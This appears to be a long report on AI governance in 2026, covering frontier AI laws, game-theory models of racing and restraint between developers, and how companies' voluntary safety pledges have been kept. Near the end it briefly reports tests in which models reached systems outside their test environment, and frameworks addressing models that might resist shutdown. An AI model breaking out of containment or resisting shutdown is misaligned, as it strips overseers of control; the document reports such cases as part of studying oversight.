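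### What governments can enforce in late 2026

Existing laws are far more modest. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on January 1, 2027. Both require frontier developers to have a safety framework and publish reports on their models' abilities and risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic wants the law to require regular risk reports and independent evaluation as well. California can penalise a breach, but developers don't need the state's approval to train or release a model.

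The federal government has avoided binding rules. Koonin describes an executive order of June 2026 that invites developers to share models with federal evaluators and specifies that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. An earlier order, from December 2025, sought to override state AI laws.

The European Union's AI Act has wider scope, but an amendment postponed its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Separate duties cover general-purpose models, including those of frontier developers, and Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, a fine could reach €1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1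 million per violation. The size of the fine matters less if developers are unsure what the law requires, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses doubts about which incidents they must report, since the Act's definition was written for AI systems and may fit the models behind them poorly.

On November 30, 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined stronger legislation for the United States. He thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable and proposes five principles instead:

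1. *Risk assessment.* Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. *Testing.* Government agencies or organisations they license would test every frontier model. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
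4. *A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.* A significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use it to improve future models.
5. *Pacing.* The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei wants a law because one reckless company could endanger the public even if all the others were careful. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. An earlier proposal from Anthropic covers enforcement in more detail. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it includes civil penalties for false statements and a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies can't choose the most lenient.

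The power to block a model would be the largest change from current law, but the government would need enough qualified staff to use it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a different proposal, which would require a federal agency to evaluate each model before release. Developers could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would hardly constrain them. Amodei's proposal would let the government block a model, but officials would have to decide using the same uncertain evidence that METR and Anthropic have argued over.

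The waiting period is easier to check, though its effect may be small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The estimate is very uncertain and assumes that the waiting requirement began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait. He also thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so American law would not be enough without an international agreement.

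Amodei would protect that lead by stopping China from buying advanced chips or renting them remotely, and by making models harder to steal. Koonin would still object that a developer could escape American supervision by moving abroad or publishing its models. Banks accept supervision partly because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. AI developers need none of these, but they do need many chips, which gives governments some leverage over them.

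Congress may consider such a law after Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation of AI, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

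### The case for imperfect enforcement

Koonin warns that a weak agreement could be worse than none, because it would slow the countries that obey it and give everyone a false sense of safety. The danger depends on how far a cheat could get before the others noticed. At the rate Carlsmith uses, a secret project with 1 percent of the leaders' computing would take more than four years to catch up, so an agreement could still be worth having even if the project went undetected for a year or two. A project with half their computing would catch up in eight months.

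Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous projects for at least a few years. Those years would also be the most valuable, since safety researchers would start with the easiest improvements. Carlsmith is more hopeful about enforcement within a single country. Governments already ban some kinds of chemical and biological weapons research, and the bans deter most people even though a few may break them.

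Koonin also supports some enforcement. He would require American developers to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, tests and incidents, and to give a government body access to those records. He would also seek narrow international agreements, such as bans on AI designed to develop biological weapons or attack the systems that control nuclear weapons. These agreements would cover only AI with few legitimate uses, so countries would give up little by obeying them. They would not slow the development of general-purpose models, which is the main goal of both Amodei and Scher and colleagues.

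Governments that don't currently want an agreement still have a reason to develop ways of checking one. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects them to try to slow AI eventually, perhaps after more serious incidents, and to use a flawed method if nobody has prepared a better one. Arms control offers a precedent. Harack and colleagues say new ways of verifying missiles helped make possible the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. If governments wait for a crisis before building traffic recorders and secure chips, they will have little more than site visits, spies and whistleblowers to rely on when they negotiate.

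## When restraint is in a developer's interest: the game theory

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if all his competitors joined it. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a mathematical model of competition under the threat of disaster.

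Enforcement matters less if developers would keep an agreement without it. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when developers would do so, given assumptions about what they want and know.

### A single choice

Suppose two developers must each choose once whether to hold back or race. The table gives one developer's payoff in any unit, such as billions of dollars.

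| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 1 |

If one developer holds back, the other gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back too. If one races, the other gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both developers race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by both holding back. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, and Axios applies the term to the AI companies. A promise to hold back won't help on its own, because each developer gains by breaking it. A fine of more than 2 for racing would solve the problem, but someone has to impose it.

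Now suppose that if one or both developers race, they cause a disaster with probability p, which leaves each developer with −10. A developer that races alone gets 5 with probability 1 − p and −10 with probability p, for an average of 5 − 15p.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −10p |
| Race | 5 − 15p | 1 − 11p |

If its rival holds back, a developer now does better by holding back too when 3 > 5 − 15p, which means when p exceeds 2/15, or about 13 percent. But racing is still the better choice if the rival races, because 1 − 11p > −10p for any p below 1. A developer that holds back while its rival races faces the same risk of disaster and gives up its share of the profits.

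When p is above 13 percent, there are therefore two *equilibria*, outcomes in which neither developer gains by changing its own choice alone. Either both hold back or both race. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. If p is 20 percent, a developer that is certain its rival will hold back gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by racing. Nobody needs to punish it for racing, but it needs a reason to believe that its rival will hold back. At this level of risk, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to do the same. If p is 15 percent, it needs to be 77 percent sure. Evidence about what the rival is doing could provide this confidence, as could an assurance contract, which binds no one until enough developers have signed.

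Developers may also disagree about p. Suppose one thinks it is 5 percent and the other 20 percent. The optimist expects 4.25 from racing alone, so it races whatever its rival does. The pessimist knows this and races too, although it expects to lose 1.2 and would have preferred mutual restraint. Both can also end up racing when both think the risk is 20 percent but one wrongly believes the other is an optimist. Convincing evidence about the risk can therefore change what developers do without any new rule, provided each knows the other has accepted the evidence.

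Companies' public support for a joint pause is weak evidence that they are in a trust dilemma. Both developers in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, and one that planned to cheat would willingly call for a pause.

The trust dilemma also depends on a second racer adding no danger. Suppose instead that each racer has an independent chance p of causing the disaster. Racing is then the best reply to racing only if p is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. If p is above 13 percent, holding back is best whatever the rival does, so trust is unnecessary. Developers who say they can race because the danger will exist anyway therefore have a much better excuse if one reckless company already creates all the risk than if each extra project adds more.

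### Repeated choices

With each new model, developers choose again whether to hold back or race, so they can respond to what others did last time. This can make restraint worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma, where p is zero. Suppose each of two developers holds back until the other races, and then races forever. Let δ, the *discount factor*, be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It is lower if a developer is impatient or expects the competition to end soon.

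Holding back forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Racing now brings 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to:

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2

Developers that value the next round at least half as much as this one can therefore keep a self-enforcing agreement. The agreement fails if they know which round is the last. Neither developer has a reason to hold back in the last round, so neither can reward restraint in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

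The calculation also assumes that developers notice racing immediately. If they notice it with probability d in each round, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + d). With a 30 percent chance of detection, δ must be at least 0.77, and with a 10 percent chance, at least 0.91. False alarms can also end an agreement if developers abandon it at the first reported breach. If monitoring wrongly reports a breach in 2 percent of months, such an agreement has only about a 48 percent chance of lasting three years. Developers could instead return to restraint after a few rounds of racing, but they must be more patient for this milder punishment to deter them.

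The possibility of a decisive lead makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose that each round of racing alone has probability w of giving the racer a permanent lead, worth 5 in every later round. The condition for restraint is then δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − w)). If w is a quarter, δ must be at least two-thirds. If w is a half or more, no amount of patience is enough, because the threat to race later cannot deter a developer that expects to have already won. Recursive self-improvement could create such a lead, so reciprocity may weaken as AI systems take over more of the research.

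Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a more realistic version of the repeated game. Two firms can develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of that maximum. Once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety does. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Writing λ for the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster, there are three cases:

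- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium.
- If λ is between that and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The factor 1 − g is the extra speed a firm gains by racing. If both firms race, each gains α − β from every unit of extra progress, so below the lower cutoff they prefer a mutual race to mutual pacing. If α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety advances at 90 percent of the maximum, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less progress by waiting for it.

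In the middle case, the threat of an endless race can sustain pacing, but only if firms discover breaches soon enough. A firm that hides its progress until it releases a model can build a lead that its rival never closes. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could reveal breaches sooner. Their model assumes the race has no finish line, so a rival can always retaliate. This assumption matters because a decisive lead would remove the threat. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, so they may race at levels of risk that the public would never accept.

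In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't start again, and each firm fears that the other may be a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster. With high trust, two firms that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever.

Faster news about a rival can make matters worse. A firm gains more by stopping first, because a willing rival will follow sooner, but it also loses less by racing until the rival has stopped. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. If time is measured in years, an immediate joint stop can't be sustained once the average delay in news falls below about 2.3 years, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only once the delay falls below about seven months. Such a small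 chance can be enough to make stopping worthwhile because racing in this example carries a 63 percent chance of disaster each year. The firms' reluctance to go first also depends on stopping being permanent, since a firm that could start again would risk less by stopping.

### How much safety developers give up

Developers also decide how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That team succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

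A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity measures how much worse losing to a rival is than winning, as a share of how much worse a disaster is than winning. If winning is worth 5, losing 0 and a disaster −10, then e is 5/15, or one-third.

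Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and then it faces an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when es/μ = 1/n. Each team therefore chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that number is above 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 − s.

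Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
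| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Lower enmity between teams makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners does. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

More information makes the race more dangerous in all these examples, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a stronger reason to cut corners. This need not undermine the case for embedded evaluators, who can provide a different kind of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and then choose once, so they can't respond to what others do. An evaluator who reports whether a company is keeping an agreed pace lets the others respond. But an evaluator who publishes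 exactly how close each company is to overtaking the leader might encourage them to race.

Even information about capability can make a race safer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that when states can see each other's capabilities, they sometimes learn that they are far apart and compete less. In their model, public information is safer than private information unless a small lead is very likely to decide the race.

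Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the current competition. The paper models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies cross this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they share a common limit on the fraction of computing they use to increase capabilities, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent.

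In Gan's model, companies race too fast because each bears only part of the danger it adds and wants the prize for arriving first. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. Devoting more computing to safety helps much less than slowing down. Even if every company had to devote 25 percent of its computing to safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54 percent.

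Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than deriving them from the model. Gan then sets the strength of competition so that the companies race at the assumed speed. The benefit of delay comes largely from assuming that safety knowledge grows steadily with time and that half of the usual progress needs no dedicated computing. If researchers need more capable models to learn much about safety, as Amodei says they did in 2023, a slower race would reduce the danger less.

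Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published every discovery immediately, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, companies keep some research private and publish the rest late. Foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

### When one side is behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that a race with a frustrated laggard can be more dangerous than a race between level competitors. In its model, two states gradually learn about a new technology. Each can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, which again measures enmity.

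When enmity is high and the laggard has a reasonable chance of winning with what it has, it gambles on a version it barely understands. Catching up would let it get the same performance more safely, so the danger would fall. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, it prefers to wait, and catching up would raise the danger. A leader could also give a laggard a reason to wait by sharing other discoveries. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models this arrangement as a self-enforcing pact.

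Making a technology safer can also increase the total risk. Suppose enmity is 0.3 and deploying the most powerful version carries a 21 percent chance of disaster. In the safest equilibrium, neither state deploys that version until it has mastered the technology. If engineers reduce the risk to 16 percent, both states deploy it at every stage. Safety research is still worth doing, but a modest improvement may lead competitors to take a risk they had been avoiding.

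The frustrated laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed* is dangerous because it can win from behind in a single attempt. If a large enough lead guaranteed victory, the laggard might give up.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind in a simulated race chose unsafe development more often. They also took account of their opponent's earlier choices, so reciprocity can spread unsafe development as well as restraint.

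*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares people with AI models, describes a game devised by Domingos and Han in which rival companies race. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. From the fifth round on, the game ends with probability 0.2 after each round. Each unsafe choice makes a company more likely to lose everything, but its rival loses nothing if that happens. The game is therefore a better guide to how people behave when they fall behind than to whether they would hold back to prevent a shared disaster.

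### Races between superpowers

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, that is a reason for the United States not to race. Some people cite this advantage as the reason to race, but a race for something that powerful could lead to war between great powers, loss of control of the AI, or the end of liberal democracy. States that put their survival first should therefore prefer to cooperate, so the paper concludes that they face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

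The argument depends mostly on the assumption about survival. If a disaster is worth −100 instead of −10 in the earlier example, holding back becomes the best reply to restraint once p exceeds 2/105, or about 2 percent. But a decisive advantage also makes trust harder. Suppose p is 20 percent. If losing the race is still worth 0, a state should hold back even if it sees only a 4 percent chance that its rival will do the same. If losing is as bad as a disaster, and each side has an even chance of winning a mutual race, that chance must be at least 69 percent. Katzke and Futerman may be right that the superpowers face a trust dilemma, but the power that makes a race so dangerous also makes it very dangerous to trust a rival that then races.

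Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's interest. Each of two states chooses to race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause, with no risk. The cost of a catastrophe, C, is a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give three ranges:

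- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they may both pause or both race, depending on trust.
- If C is above 8.9, both pause, whatever they expect of each other.

These states race if enmity, e, is above about 0.39 and pause if it is below about 0.10. More uncertainty about the technology favours restraint, because it makes cutting corners less likely to decide who wins. Doubling that uncertainty in the model lowers the two cutoffs to about 0.8 and 2.2.

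States with unequal capabilities may make different choices. If C is 2 and the leader would have an 88 percent chance of winning when both sides take the same precautions, the leader pauses and the laggard races. A moratorium could therefore fail even when it is in the leader's interest.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a pause removes all the risk and doesn't delay the benefits, which makes pausing look attractive. In their model, one state still ends up with safe superintelligence when both pause. If a pause left some risk, or lasted for decades, a catastrophe would have to be worse for pausing to be worthwhile. They also argue that states increasingly see loss of control as damaging, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but a government can set up a safety institute and still want to win the race.

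### Promises with a penalty

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, ask whether developers would choose to be bound by a safety agreement. In their model, developers compete in pairs for a large prize. Unsafe development is s times as fast as safe development but may lose the developer everything. With s at 1.5, there are three ranges of risk:

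- Below about 33 percent, unsafe development is better for both developers, because its speed outweighs the risk.
- Between 33 and 78 percent, both would be better off if they were safe, but competition favours being unsafe.
- Above 78 percent, competition favours being safe.

Punishing all unsafe development would help in the middle range but could discourage worthwhile risks in the lowest range. Han and colleagues instead let developers choose whether to commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and a penalty slows down any developer that breaks it. A developer that refuses to commit can take risks without a penalty, but its rival may then do the same.

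Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies do well. When the risk is low, most develop quickly and refuse to commit to a safety agreement. When the risk is in the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy is to commit, stay safe with partners who also commit, and punish those who cheat. As the risk rises further, developers stay safe without needing an agreement.

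This result depends on penalties. Developers join voluntarily, but if one breaks its commitment, its partner can see this, and either the partner or an outside institution can punish it. The model therefore provides little support for pledges that nobody can enforce. It also assumes that a disaster hurts only the developers that took the risk. If the public could be harmed too, unsafe development might be a bad idea even in the lowest range, where Han and colleagues would leave it unpunished.

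Punishing a cheat must also do little harm to the developer that punishes it. When punishment slows both equally, some developers start to join agreements they intend to break.

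## Voluntary pledges and how they have been kept

Most of AI companies' promises carry no penalty for breaking them, unlike the agreements in Han and colleagues' model. Even so, Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes voluntary commitments as the mechanism that actually governs the most capable AI systems. That description understates the role of new laws in California and Europe, but companies still largely decide when to hold back.

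### How a promise without a penalty can work

A company may keep a promise that nobody can enforce if it would lose something else by breaking it. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer whose rival holds back gains 2 by racing. If the developer has publicly promised to hold back, and would lose more than 2 in sales, staff and goodwill by breaking its word, it does better to keep the promise. This assumes the developer expects to be found out. If it expects only a 30 percent chance of that, the loss must be more than about 6.7 to have the same effect.

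When recruits tell Amodei they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He calls the process a "Race to the Top" and thinks customers and the media can have a similar effect. He offers no figures, and he runs the company whose strategy the story supports. His account is still plausible, because few people can do frontier research and several rich companies want to hire them.

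Staff have won promises from their employers before. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, the company promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, and no authority could object. Staff don't always push to restrain management. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he was reinstated, and he returned within five days. The board had a duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to its investors, but it couldn't resist the staff's pressure.

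A precise promise is easier to check, but only for people who can see the relevant facts. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share. That month, OpenAI dissolved the team, and one of its leaders, Jan Leike, resigned, complained publicly that safety had taken a back seat, and joined Anthropic. Breaking its word hurt OpenAI, but too late to help the team, and the public learned of the breach only because insiders talked.

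Concerns may also stay inside a company until after an accident. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in, and the company ignored them.

### The promises of 2023

The first large set of pledges dates from July 2023, when seven companies made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

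1. test their models for dangerous abilities, using both staff and outsiders;
2. share information about risks with governments and one another;
3. protect the *weights*, or parameters, of unreleased models from theft;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated content;
6. report publicly on what their models can and can't do;
7. do research on risks to society;
8. use AI to work on major social problems.

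Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how well all 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched what each company had published by the end of 2024, partly with a language model. For each indicator, a company scored 1 if its documents showed that it had done what was required and 0 otherwise.

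The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places, each with at least 60 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, showed evidence for only about half of the indicators on average.

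These scores measure disclosure better than conduct. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would get the same zero as one that left them unprotected. Companies have a good reason not to describe their security in detail, and only the sixth commitment required them to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that companies which make promises in public should show publicly how they keep them. The scores can also be too high, because they rely on each company's own account of what it did.

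Some of the zeros may not be breaches. The first seven companies' commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. Several later signatories, such as Adobe and Salesforce, mainly sold products built with AI, and it makes little sense to mark down a company for failing to protect frontier model weights it doesn't have.

The study also can't show what difference the promises made. A company that tests its models because its customers insist on it would have scored just as well without signing. To find out, someone would have to compare the companies' conduct before and after the pledge, or signatories with similar companies that didn't sign. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months on what they have done to meet each commitment and what they changed because of it. The White House created no way to monitor the 2023 commitments.

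### Seoul and the companies' own policies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. These went further than the White House list. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, that defined what level of risk from a model would be intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company chose its own threshold and would judge for itself whether a model had reached it.

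Twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework by the end of 2025, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all the frameworks would have scored 52 percent, so known methods could have made up much of the shortfall. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* for December 2025 graded eight companies more broadly. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Both scorecards depend on their assessors' views of good safety work, and a low score for a framework doesn't mean that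 the company failed to follow it.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation for the model some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google denied the accusation, and the commitments did not name anyone who could settle the dispute.

Companies can also change their frameworks, adding or removing protections. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover models that might resist being shut down. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking models' persuasive abilities as a catastrophic risk under its framework, and it reserved the right to relax some safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without them.

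Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the most instructive case because it began with the clearest promise. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic divided models into levels of danger, specified safeguards for each level, and promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Under the policy, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections against theft and against misuse for making weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. But about a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for such models so that the standard no longer required protection against theft by some employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. The change, which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out, may have been reasonable, but it made the standard easier to meet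 shortly before Anthropic applied it.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It also said it couldn't meet some of the highest security standards without help from governments and the rest of the industry. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and mentions delaying development only under conditions that depend partly on its competitors. In place of the old promise, Anthropic committed to publishing safety goals and regular risk reports.

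The change has some merit, because a promise that a company would break under pressure gives false comfort, and the reports have given METR and others something to criticise. But the original promise was valuable mainly because it would apply when stopping was expensive. Anthropic already knew in 2023 that competitors were likely to keep going. It withdrew the promise as the models approached the levels of danger at which it would have mattered most, and the company suffered little beyond bad publicity.

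California's frontier AI law penalises departures from a published framework, but a large developer can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes it harder to break a promise quietly. It may also encourage companies to promise less, because a vague or modest framework is easier to comply with.

### The White House Accord

The companies made another set of promises in the months after the Hugging Face break-in. In early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House and agreed on a voluntary framework, but the government kept the rules private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Because the rules are private, the public can hardly shame a company for breaking them.

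The next agreement was public. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later White House statements list as SpaceX. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" here is simply Trump's preferred name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

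1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors what its models can do and whether they are aligned, in training and in use. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical risks and ensures that models don't break into other systems.
2. *An internal team.* Its members check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. *An external auditor or evaluator.* An independent organisation assesses the controls.
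4. *A committee of the board.* Independent directors receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that the company acts on them.

This structure is sensible and resembles the way banks and public companies check their accounts. It also addresses a failure that had just happened, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed tests in which models reached systems outside the test environment. But the accord does not limit what a company may build. A company could follow all four points and still develop a very dangerous model as fast as it liked, as long as it monitored the model and reported to its board.

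Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Asked what would happen when models were not used for good, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch the people responsible. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies for deceiving consumers. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start", and according to its text, the measures might one day become law.

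Opinions of the accord differ mostly over whether a voluntary commitment can be enough. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a positive step in many ways. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a large loophole because nobody audits the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited assessments and would gain if the accord required them, but her concern is fair because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

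The accord originally had no deadlines, but the six companies agreed to some when they met the government's AI task force on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
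| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

Deadlines are an improvement because anyone can tell on January 1 whether a company has named an auditor, but they are also easy to meet. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have promised only to "aim" for the committee meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company will write its own minimum standards. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

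Some signatories had already begun work that fits the accord. Amodei reports that Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI now keeps its frontier training off the live internet and uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in their own containment. But both companies had planned such measures in response to their own accidents, so little of this work is due to the accord.

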